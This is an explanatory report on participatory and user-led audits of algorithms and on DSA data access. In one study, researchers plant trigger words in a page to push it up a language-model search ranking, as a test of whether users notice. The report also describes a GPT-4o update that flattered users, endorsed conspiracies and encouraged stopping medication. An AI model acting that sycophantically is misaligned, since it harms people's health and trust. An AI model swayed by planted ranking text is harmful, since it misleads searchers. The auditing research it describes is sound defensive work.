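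Participatory design also involves users, but its purpose is to improve a product. If TikTok invited teenagers to try a new break reminder and suggest improvements, that would be participatory design. An audit would check whether the existing reminder is good enough, so that others can hold TikTok to account if it isn't.

Rezk and colleagues see intent as the key difference, but one workshop can easily serve both purposes. A better test is probably what happens to a bad result. A designer can ignore a teenager's suggestion, but somebody should have to respond to an audit finding. None of the research projects described below gave participants the power to make a company respond.

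Audits that involve ordinary people differ in who sets the standard, who tests the system and who interprets the results.

| Form | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who interprets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit, for comparison | A law, the company or the auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Crowdsourced audit | Researchers | Paid workers, in small separate tasks | Researchers |
| Everyday audit | Users | Users, on their own initiative | Users, in public discussion |
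| End-user audit | A person without technical training | The same person, with software | The same person |
| Community-led audit | The affected community | The community and professional auditors | The community and professional auditors |
| User-engaged audit | Users, with guidance from the organiser | Users | Mostly the company's staff |

A crowdsourced audit is not participatory in the sense used here, even if it involves hundreds of ordinary people, because they follow instructions and have no say in what counts as a harm.

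Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a procedure in which the community first identifies the system that worries it, such as a hiring algorithm that seems to discriminate, and auditors then help investigate. If a company chose the system instead, it could avoid the one causing trouble.

End-user audits use software to apply one person's judgement to more outputs than she could label herself. According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), Lam and colleagues showed in 2022 that non-technical people can investigate a whole system with help forming hypotheses and collecting and presenting evidence. With their tool, IndieLabel, a person labels a few of a model's outputs, and the software estimates how she would label the rest.

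Companies have also organised user-engaged audits of their own products. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) draws on 12 practitioners with experience of such audits. Three had involved users on their own initiative, to help them argue inside their organisations for fixing unfair behaviour.

### Audits that users started themselves

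Research on participatory audits grew partly out of cases in which users exposed a harmful algorithm without an organiser. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. Their cases include small business owners who investigated whether the review site Yelp favoured its advertisers, and travellers who noticed Booking.com's ratings did not match their expectations.

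The best-known case concerns the software that Twitter, now X, used to crop large photos automatically. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that the preview of a picture of himself and a Black colleague showed only him. Other users began testing the software. Some put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell far apart in one tall image, so that the preview could show only one of them, and then swapped their positions. The software appeared to select McConnell every time.

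Twitter had tested the software for bias before using it, but not with pictures like these. The company apologised, removed the algorithm in May 2021 and then held a public competition to find other biases in the code.

Shen and colleagues describe four phases in participatory audits: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, users test their explanations for it and, ideally, the company responds. They argue that expert audits miss some harms because the experts don't foresee how people will use a system, or lack the background to recognise what is offensive. One team spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that describes images. It learned only after the launch that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

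In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about four cases, including Twitter's. They concluded that spreading the news and expressing anger seemed more important than careful testing for getting a response. At least three of the four cases led to some change, but the researchers chose prominent cases, so this is not a typical success rate.

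Everyday audits also depend on users being able to see what the system does and try again with a different input. Anyone could upload another photo to Twitter and see the result. A job applicant who receives a rejection email sees neither her ranking nor anyone else's, and she can't easily remove a two-year employment gap from her CV and resubmit it to see what changes.

### WeAudit: a procedure for ordinary users

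Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make this kind of testing more systematic with *WeAudit*, a website for auditing image generators, which create pictures from a written prompt.

The team began by watching 11 people aged 18 to 80 look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. Ten of them had never used such a system. Many sensed that something was wrong but couldn't explain it. One compared the images for "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that all the poor people wore the same style of clothes, but couldn't say why this was a problem. Examples of known biases helped people start, though some then tested for little else.

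The team also interviewed seven industry practitioners who had tried to involve users in evaluating generative AI. They wanted reports to state what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. They also needed to separate useful reports from noise without discarding the concerns of minorities. From both groups' answers, the team derived six design goals and then a procedure with six steps:

1. **Explore.** The user tries prompts that might produce something harmful, and can look at examples from earlier expert audits.
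2. **Inspect.** She compares the images from two prompts side by side.
3. **Reflect.** She considers whether the images could harm her or people she knows, and can return to her earlier prompts.
4. **Report.** She describes what she saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.
5. **Discuss.** Other users comment on the report in a forum.
6. **Verify.** Other people judge whether the report is clear and whether they can understand the harm.

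The steps form two overlapping loops, one for investigating and one for deliberating, because users may go back and try new prompts after reading a comment in the forum.

In the main evaluation, 45 students at an American university used WeAudit for 40 minutes each and could then join the forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan noticed nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they saw that those for "Indian people" were much better in quality. Comparison probably helps because most people can see that one set of images is worse than another, even though few know what a fair set should look like.

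The reports covered a narrow range of harms. Users could tag the groups affected, and 69% of those tags concerned race or gender. WeAudit showed users the topics others had neglected, and this led some to try new ones, but a large gap in coverage remained.

Students who viewed more examples reported more harms for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), but those who viewed many often submitted close variations of them. One student saw an example about "professional" and "unprofessional" hairstyles and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to find a bias that someone has already pointed out.

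For the last step, the team paid 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of them could understand why the user found the images harmful, though they did not necessarily agree. In a few cases, the researchers understood a harm that most of the checkers did not, perhaps because few checkers belonged to the group concerned. Suppose one person in ten shares a user's background and five randomly chosen people check her report. The chance that most of them share her background is less than 1%. If checkers decided by vote, they could therefore easily dismiss the reports that experts most need from users.

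The forum partly made up for this, because people who disagreed had to give reasons. It attracted 62 comments from 17 students, including several who wrote few reports of their own but enjoyed discussing other people's.

Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the results. They found the reports useful and could imagine using WeAudit in their work, but the reports were about Stable Diffusion rather than the practitioners' own products. The evaluation therefore shows that users can write reports developers want to read, but it does not show whether developers will act on them.

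The practitioners also asked how to pay users fairly. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted, and some who submitted the fewest reports had the most original findings. Paying per report would penalise these students, while paying for time could reward people who only pretend to test.

### PHAWM: audits by patients, parents and teachers

WeAudit's users could see the images they were judging, but people subject to a prediction about their health or their children often see neither the prediction nor the data behind it. The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM), led by the University of Glasgow, develops tools that people without AI expertise can use to audit predictive and generative AI systems. It began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding and involves seven British universities.

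Scotland's health service uses SPARRA, a test case for participatory auditing, to predict who will need emergency hospital treatment within the next year. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops about SPARRA in late 2024. The team chose 12 participants from 96 applicants, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. The participants wanted audits to be continuous, especially before release and at every major change to the system.

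They named possible harms fairly easily. They thought the most important was that SPARRA might give inaccurate scores to patients with little access to resources, which could affect when doctors diagnose them. They found it much harder to turn this harm into a measurement. One proposal was to check whether these patients received the same average score as everyone else.

That measure could be misleading. Suppose 20% of poorer patients and 10% of richer patients will need emergency treatment. Accurate predictions would fail the test because their averages would differ between the groups, while predictions that averaged 15% for both groups would pass despite understating the risk to poorer patients. A better test would compare the predictions with actual admissions in each group. The participants had identified a plausible harm but needed a statistician to help them check for it.

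They also wanted to use income or employment to identify patients with little access to resources, but SPARRA's underlying data don't include this information. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that developers may have to collect more data before anyone can audit some harms.

In a later study, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents audited SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand children's bonds with their caregivers. According to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), the participants again found measurement daunting, although step-by-step prompts and examples helped. They wanted to record benefits as well as harms, and to have a third option for results that fitted neither "pass" nor "fail".

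PHAWM drew on these findings in developing its methods. *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing* (O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson, 2025) presents an interactive diagram that guides an auditor through an audit. The route depends on whether the system makes predictions or generates content, and on whether the auditor can see all, some or none of its workings. The diagram uses "event" instead of "harm" because an event can be good or bad and people disagree about what counts as a harm.

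In February 2026, the project released its first workbench, a free, open-source tool that takes an organisation through four stages. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes them:

1. The organisation that starts the audit describes its AI system in plain language.
2. It invites participants, including people whom the system's decisions will affect.
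3. The participants identify possible effects, choose how to measure them and decide what result would be good enough. The system passes or fails each participant's criteria.
4. The organisation collects the results and plans what to do about them.

If the supermarket used the workbench on its CV-screening tool, applicants could require that a career gap make no difference to the ranking. But the supermarket would write the description, invite the applicants and decide how to respond. This would create a conflict of interest similar to the one under the DSA, where very large services choose and pay their own auditors. For example, the supermarket could invite only people it had hired, who are unlikely to object to the ranking.

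### The Glasgow search study

PHAWM researchers have also tested the method on search engines, in a study by Rezk and colleagues. They held three two-and-a-half-hour workshops in November and December 2025, with 21 participants in total. They recruited participants through posters and mailing lists on their university campus and paid them £40 each. Participants did not need to know anything about AI. Most were under 35, and many were students or researchers, but the group also included a retired educator, a service designer and an analytics manager.

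The workshops began with an audit of TikTok under Article 27(1) of the DSA, the duty to explain recommendations and any options for changing them. Participants reviewed TikTok's help pages and terms, then discussed whether the explanation was clear and whether an option counts as meaningful if users can only influence the feed indirectly by watching videos. This was a training exercise, so the study reports no finding on whether TikTok complied. The rest of the workshops covered search engines, to which Article 27 does not apply.

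Next, the organisers searched Wikipedia for "chemist" and asked the participants what was missing from the results. The word can mean a scientist or, in Britain, a pharmacy, and the biographies lacked diversity in gender and ethnicity. The participants then wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They mentioned relevance most often, followed by lack of bias, accuracy and control over the results.

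Rezk and colleagues were struck by how consistent these answers were across the workshops. Participants chose and explained their standards, but the organisers' instructions had suggested that they think about fairness, unbiased ranking, accuracy, transparency and relevance. Three of the four most common answers were on that list.

### Two ways to rank a famous doctor

For the main tasks, the team built a search engine for a copy of the English Wikipedia. It could rank pages in two ways. The older method, BM25, looks for pages that contain the words in the query. The newer one, MonoT5, uses a language model to reorder BM25's top 100 results by how well their meaning fits the query.

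The participants first searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, which did badly because few pages about famous doctors contain the word "famous". They then repeated the search with MonoT5 and got mostly biographies.

To check that the two methods differed, the team calculated their NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a score from 0 to 1 that gives relevant pages more credit the higher they appear. In a common version, each relevant page earns 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and about 0.29 for tenth. The score is the total divided by the highest possible total. If at least ten relevant pages exist, a top ten with only one of them, in fourth place, scores about 0.09.

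BM25 scored 0.09 on "famous doctor" and MonoT5 scored 1. These figures rest on one researcher's judgement of which pages were relevant.

The participants agreed that MonoT5 was better, but they noticed a lack of diversity in the results that the perfect score did not reflect. One participant wrote on a note, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European". A ranking can put ten relevant biographies at the top and still leave out nearly every woman, which Rezk and colleagues see as an example of what technical measures miss.

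That is true of NDCG, which measures only relevance, but less true of expert audits in general. Experts have other measures of how much exposure a ranking gives to different groups, and the Wikipedia pages came from a research competition on that subject. The "chemist" exercise had also just drawn the participants' attention to gender and ethnicity. An expert who looked for the imbalance would have found it, but someone has to decide that it matters before an expert will look for it.

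In the third task, participants could switch between the two methods and see details such as the country a page was about and how often people viewed it. They could filter the results by these details or balance them automatically with an "auto-fairness" button. Before using each control, they wrote down what they expected it to do, and afterwards they recorded what it did.

The controls helped participants see patterns of bias but often seemed to come too late to correct them. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The comparison fits because MonoT5 can reorder only the 100 pages that BM25 has already found. If BM25 leaves out a famous Nigerian surgeon, no setting in MonoT5 can add her to the results.

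### What the participants wanted

After the search tasks, the participants discussed how search engines affect them, their communities and society. Rezk and colleagues sorted their concerns into four groups.

| Type of impact | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|
| On knowledge | Misinformation, too much trust in faulty rankings, the effort of checking whether a source is credible |
| On representation | Results that look alike, missing minority views |
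| On the search system itself | Unknown sources, manipulation, no way to complain, power in the hands of a few companies |
| On society | Political polarisation, stereotypes, an unfair advantage for content that AI has optimised for ranking |

The workshop did not measure whether these concerns are justified, and two search queries could not have shown political polarisation. The study also says that participants saw cumulative harm in repeatedly encountering Western sources, but their evidence must have come mostly from experience outside the workshop. That experience is a good reason to investigate the possible harm, which an expert audit of a single day's results might miss.

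The participants repeatedly asked where the information came from. One, who had worked in education, recalled teaching students to check who was behind a website, using a page of terrible claims about Nelson Mandela that turned out to come from the Ku Klux Klan. The participants also wanted to know how the system ranked pages and who had set the criteria.

An explanation alone was not enough for participants, who also wanted to correct a ranking or report a harmful result. Some found it frustrating to see a problem they could do nothing about. The DSA likewise gives search engine users no right to have a result reconsidered.

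### Why did the planted page go unnoticed?

In the last task, the participants used MonoT5 to search for "Tylenol", an American brand of painkiller. The team had secretly altered one of the pages, a biography of Helen Keaney, by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and to the summary shown in the results. MonoT5 rates each page by completing a short template that contains the word "relevant". It fills in either "true" or "false", and the presence of these words in a page can distort the rating. The change moved the biography from 17th place into the top five.

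The organisers showed only five results, to make the planted page easier to notice, and told everyone to read all five summaries carefully. The participants still accepted the ranking at first, and one note called the results "quite relevant". The participants became suspicious only after the organisers asked them several times to look more closely at individual results. Someone then pointed out that the Keaney summary read strangely and named Tylenol twice in its list of brands. Others suspected a publicity stunt.

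Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust. When BM25 failed, the participants saw that it matched words too literally. MonoT5 had given them sensible results, so they assumed it understood the query and stopped questioning whether each page belonged in the results. After the organisers revealed the trick, one person admitted thinking that "AI would be wiser".

This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Every group did the tasks in the same order, and no group searched for Tylenol without first seeing MonoT5 do well. Other causes could have produced the same result:

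- The task came last, when people may have been tired.
- Tylenol is not a common brand in Britain, so a British participant might not know which results to expect.
- The comment about a list of brands suggests that Keaney had some real connection with Tylenol, which would make her page look less out of place.

The study also doesn't report how many of the 21 noticed the planted page before the organisers prompted them. A follow-up could give half the groups the Tylenol task first, or show half the same five results under the label "keyword search". If those groups noticed the page more often, trust would be the likely reason.

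*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a different kind of help, in which 71 people used AI assistants to test a shopping chatbot. The assistants broadened what people explored, but the testers often accepted the assistants' judgements and draft reports with few changes. In both studies, people whose job was to find faults relied on a system that seemed competent.

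This makes it hard to interpret a participatory audit that finds no problems. If 20 users test a search engine and report no manipulation, there may be none, or it may have fooled them. Organisers could plant a few faults, as the Glasgow team did, and count how many the users find. If the users miss most of the planted faults, a report of no real ones is very weak evidence that there are none.

### Do users find what experts miss?

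Users sometimes find faults that a company's own tests missed, as in the cases of Twitter and the mislabelled mosques. The evidence from organised participatory audits is weaker, because the studies described here did not have a separate group of experts test the same system for comparison.

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 workshop where 16 queer people examined four types of AI system in small groups. They had 30 minutes for the analysis and worked from written descriptions, without testing any real product. The group that discussed software for removing sexual images argued that the most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit", because software using a definition based on narrow norms would also remove pictures of drag performers and transgender people. Another group worried that a therapy chatbot might learn from old records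 that treat being queer as an illness.

All four groups traced harms to the earliest stages of development, when a company decides what problem to solve and collects its data. But they used the same worksheet, which asked about those stages, and Pranav and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the agreement. The participants also had technical backgrounds in AI, so the workshop is weak evidence of what other queer people would notice.

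PHAWM has somewhat better evidence of new findings. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants named effects missing from existing lists of AI harms. Comparing those effects with published lists is easier than checking what a hypothetical expert would have missed, but it doesn't show that the effects occur in practice.

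The Glasgow search study has the same limit. Its participants came from one campus and chose neither the queries nor the system, which the researchers had built for the workshops. Its results show what users can notice and what they want from a search engine, but not how often Google or ChatGPT misleads people. Building their own system let the researchers plant a page in the search results without deceiving the public, as they would have done on Google. They also knew exactly what was wrong with the system, so they could see what participants missed.

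Rezk and colleagues present participatory audits as a complement to expert audits, and their workshops support this fairly well. An expert who compared the Keaney page with the original Wikipedia article would have found the added words at once. But MonoT5's perfect score for "famous doctor" would not, on its own, have given an expert any reason to ask whether women were missing from the results.

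## Can reports and data from many users support continuous monitoring?

Reports and data from many users can support continuous monitoring, but so far they have done so mostly in fields other than AI. For example, reporting systems have helped find vaccine side effects. A chatbot or video feed may change the week after a one-time workshop audit. Three kinds of evidence could come in all year: reports from people who think a system has harmed them, data that users donate about what a service showed them, and data that platforms must give researchers under Article 40 of the DSA. Data access under Article 40 has started slowly, and by mid-September 2026 no authority had approved a request for a platform's internal data.

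### How many users does it take to find a fault?

Suppose a fault affects a share p of a search engine's users. If n people test the engine independently, the chance that none of them encounters the fault is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a group of 21 people, the size of the Glasgow search study, has about a 19% chance of encountering the fault, and a group of 300 has about a 95% chance.

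These figures are too high for most workshops. Participants often type the same queries, so 21 people may make far fewer than 21 independent tries. People who encounter a fault may not recognise it or bother to report it. If only one in ten affected people reports the fault, 300 users have about a 26% chance of producing at least one report, and it takes about 3,000 users to reach 95%.

A very large service has more than enough users for their reports to support continuous monitoring. If 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million monthly search users in the EU encountered a fault and one in 1,000 of those reported it, OpenAI would receive about 1,600 reports a month. Working out what the reports had in common would be harder than collecting them.

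### Pooling individual reports

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon complained online that it agreed with almost anything. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026), Dai, Raji and colleagues use the case to argue for permanent reporting systems, which they first proposed in 2025.

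Social media worked as an informal reporting system in this case because the fault affected nearly everyone and led to funny or alarming posts. A fault that affected only Maltese speakers would probably not go viral. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises after long conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit threads read as individual stories. They accept that the problem was also harder to fix than one bad update.

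Under the proposal, anyone who uses an AI system or is affected by it can report a specific experience at any time. An administrator combines the reports to look for patterns, and some patterns lead to action.

A report might describe one exchange with a chatbot, ideally with the text, or a change over several weeks. It might also include the person's age or other characteristics, how serious the problem seemed, and what a better result would have been. What a report needs to include depends on the harm. The administrator may need little more than each complainant's demographic details to find out whether a bank's software treats one group of applicants worse, but it needs the conversation itself to find dangerous advice from a chatbot.

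The method of combining reports also depends on the harm. An administrator looking for a particular harm can run a statistical test for it. Otherwise, the administrator can use software to group similar descriptions and then read the largest groups.

| System | Who collects the reports | Pattern that triggers action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines in the United States (existing) | Public health agencies | People report a side effect unusually often | More research, public warnings |
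| AI that writes notes of doctors' appointments (studied in practice) | The hospital | The same kind of error recurs and could harm patients | Guidance for staff, feedback to the developer |
| A bank's loan software (hypothetical) | A non-profit organisation | One group suffers disproportionate harm | Gathering evidence for a lawsuit |
| ChatGPT (hypothetical) | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour is widespread | Return to the previous model |

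Each kind of administrator has its own weakness. The company knows when it changed the system and can repair it, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A non-profit can go to the press or to court, but it knows little beyond what people report. A hospital or an employer can pressure its supplier but may not want to collect evidence against itself.

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Well-known AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many products, so they reveal little about how any one product behaves. Under the AI Act, providers report serious incidents, but they have to learn about the harm first.

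The main precedent is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Officials look for illnesses that people report more often than expected, and they have discovered several side effects this way. They don't treat a single report as proof that a vaccine caused an illness.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau instead passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the database of these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that resulted from it. The DSA's complaint procedures, which also deal with cases one by one, are closer to this model.

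### More harm, or more willingness to report?

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them over 65, and receives 400 reports of misleading health advice. The older users make up 10% of users but file 100 of the reports, or 25%. They file one report for every 10 users, compared with one for every 30 among everyone else (300 reports from 9,000 people), so they report three times as often.

Two very different situations could produce these numbers:

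| | Over-65s who received bad advice | Share of them who reported it | Others who received bad advice | Share of them who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm | 300 of 1,000 | One third | 900 of 9,000 | One third |
| More willingness to report | 200 of 1,000 | One half | 1,800 of 9,000 | One sixth |

The reports alone cannot show whether older users suffer more harm or are only more willing to report it, because they leave out people who received bad advice and did not report it. The administrator could ask a random sample of 300 users from each group. If older users suffer more harm, about 90 of them and 30 of the others should describe the problem. If they are only more willing to report it, about 60 in each group should.

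Some people won't recognise bad health advice, so a doctor might need to check a random sample of the chatbot's answers to each group instead. Reports of a fault that affects everyone equally, such as an outage, would be a clue that is easier to get. If older users also file three times as many reports about outages, they are probably just more willing to report.

The same uncertainty can hide harm. If users in one group receive bad advice three times as often as other users but are a third as likely to report it, the group's report rate will be the same as everyone else's.

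*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an administrator can still draw a limited conclusion without such extra data. The administrator first divides the group's share of reports by its share of users, which here gives 25% ÷ 10% = 2.5. They then divide the result by the highest plausible ratio of the group's reports per harmful event to the average. If older users file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as average, their risk is at least 2.5 ÷ 1.25, or twice the average. If they might file 2.5 times as many, the figures are no evidence of extra harm.

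The reports don't contain that second number, so somebody has to estimate or assume it. But the method shows how large the difference in willingness to report would have to be to explain away the pattern, so a company and its critics can argue about whether the difference is that large.

### A test that can run all year

Another problem is that an administrator who applies an ordinary statistical test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues adapted tests that allow for constant checking, one of which works like a series of bets.

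For the chatbot, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of one euro and bets that older users will file more than their 10% share of reports. In a simple version, each report from an older user multiplies the stake by 1.45, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.95. These odds are fair because, if older users file 10% of reports, the stake stays the same on average (0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1). If they file 25 of the first 100 reports, the stake grows to about 231 euros.

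The more groups the administrator compares, the larger a group's stake must become before it is flagged. If the administrator compares 20 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, it flags a group when its stake reaches 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 euros. It would therefore have flagged the older users by the hundredth report. The real test also adjusts the size of its bets as reports arrive. A flag shows only that a group files too many reports, and the group may just be more willing to report.

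Dai and colleagues tried the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Studies identifying young men as the group most at risk came later. The team knew in hindsight which illness to examine, but doctors' case reports had already raised suspicion of a link to myocarditis early in 2021.

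Their second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which an earlier investigation had found racial disparities. The team was looking for groups whose members were often refused loans despite healthy finances. Nobody had filed reports about these refusals, so the team simulated reports under three assumptions about who would complain. In its most sensitive setting, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on the assumption. Members of the groups it flagged first were 65% to 70% more likely than average to be refused despite healthy finances.

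This experiment was harder than the vaccine one, with 115 groups and some complaints from people with poor finances. When the team required a group to have 1.8 times its expected share of reports, instead of 1.2 times, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A faster test was less reliable, and in one setting the groups it flagged first had a risk only 5% above average.

The simulation also assumed that people with similar finances were equally likely to complain, whatever their race, age or sex. Real people's likelihood of complaining may vary more, for instance because some don't speak the language of the complaint form.

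### Donated data

A report depends on someone noticing a problem. With data donation, people share records of what a service showed or paid them, often through a browser extension, and researchers look for patterns that no individual could see.

Dai and colleagues describe two examples. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, gathered data on YouTube through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos that people regretted watching, some of which broke YouTube's own rules. The problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

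The other example, FairFare, collects data from ride-hailing drivers and calculates how much the companies really pay them. Drivers used the results to organise, and the data also directly affected legislation. In both projects, many participants had already suspected the problem. Pooling their data made it harder for companies to dismiss each complaint as an isolated case.

People who install an extension called RegretsReporter are probably unhappier with YouTube than most, so their data can't show what share of all viewers regret what they watch. Comparisons within the group, such as between recommended videos and videos the same people searched for, are more reliable. Researchers who need figures for the whole population could invite a random sample of users and pay them to take part, though some would still refuse.

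### Data access under Article 40

Users who donate their data can reveal what a platform showed them, but not what the company knows. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from very large services to study systemic risks to society in the EU, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains.

Since 2023, researchers have had the right under Article 40(12) to apply directly to companies for data that is already public, such as posts. According to Bruns, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports inconsistent forms, delays and poor data in the first year.

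The Commission's December 2025 fine on X partly concerned the duty to give researchers access to data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject researchers because of their location, or use their terms to ban automated collection of public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* adds that platforms can't refuse researchers solely for not belonging to an institution.

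Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, such as individual recommendation histories and internal documents. The Digital Services Coordinator in the country where the company is established must approve, or "vet", researchers before they can get this data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also keep the data secure, request no more than they need, study systemic risks in the EU and publish their results free of charge.

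This route opened in late October 2025, about 20 months later than planned, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but its opinion is not binding. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán makes most final decisions. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025).

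Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first applications, which they and a colleague made for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, and on 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven criteria. The regulator did not accept that they had proved they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. They blame themselves for much of this and now advise treating an application as a legal procedure, with help from the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

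Far fewer researchers have applied for data access than expected. In a 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 of 116 respondents planned to apply within a year, making 602 requests in total, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that authorities across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the scheme started. They had approved none by 16 September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026).

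Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that strict checks are reasonable for data about what millions of people watched. But approval covers particular data for one research project, so it suits a single study better than permanent monitoring.

Public data is more promising for continuous monitoring. In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation in Berlin, and its partners asked several platforms for a daily overview of the most viral posts in every member state (*Reality check and a special present*, 2025). The DSA's public database of moderation decisions updates almost in real time, but it records what platforms removed or restricted, not what people saw.

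Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Its route to publicly accessible data will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Researchers would need vetted access or conversations donated by users to study real use.

### AlgorithmWatch and Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch fears that people will read them instead of visiting news sites, which would then lose income. In the week that the new rules took effect, it applied to the German coordinator for data on how many people still click through to websites and how many read the summary and stay on Google. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes the application and a test in September 2025 in which several summaries claimed that Olaf Scholz was still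 Germany's chancellor.

MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that, according to the Commission, Google had assessed the risks of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU. AlgorithmWatch complained that the details were still unknown. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for its investigation, but Weller's statement 12 days later makes this unlikely.

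AlgorithmWatch used an interface that Google provides for researchers under the DSA to study three German state elections, submitting almost 4,500 queries in July 2026 (Reuter, 2026, *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen*). Questions about opinion polls never produced an AI Overview, while those about parties and candidates did 40% to 50% of the time. Almost half of the links in the summaries led to fewer than ten sources, and the summaries often described candidates' positions in flattering terms. Google replied that its AI search features are designed to be neutral and objective and don't appear for every search.

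AlgorithmWatch could repeat these queries every week and notice when Google changes something. But it chose the queries itself, so the results don't show what voters asked or whether they clicked on a link. Donated search histories could help answer both questions.

Other evidence on clicks comes from a field experiment, which found that clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8% in searches with an AI Overview (Seyfferth, 2026, *AI Overviews kosten laut Feldversuch 40 Prozent der Klicks*). In the United Kingdom, Google has had to report clicks from AI Overviews since 3 December 2026 (Dobler, 2026, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*). A general duty to report such figures avoids the need to vet each researcher, but it covers only the figures that the regulator thought to require.

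### Does the AI Act have an equivalent?

Reports and data from many users can't support continuous monitoring, because the AI Act gives authorities access to companies' documents and systems but gives outside researchers no right to data about how a system performs in use. A university that suspects the CV-screening tool penalises career gaps can't demand the supermarket's logs, even after December 2027. It would have to ask the companies, or ask applicants to donate their CVs and results.

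Dai and colleagues cite Articles 85 and 87 of the AI Act as examples of individual reporting. Article 85 gives people the right to complain to an authority, and Article 87 protects people who report breaches, such as employees. Neither article requires an authority to combine reports and look for groups that suffer more harm, though an authority could choose to do so.

### False reports, privacy and cooperation

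A small campaign could distort a reporting system. In the chatbot example, suppose older users report at the same rate as everyone else and file about 33 genuine reports. If a rival company or group of activists added 67 false ones, older users would again appear to report three times as often as others.

The administrator could check a random sample of 40 of the 100 reports, and should find about 27 false ones. It could also accept only reports that include proof of a real conversation, limit the number per account and look for sudden bursts of similar text. Each restriction would also discourage some people with genuine complaints.

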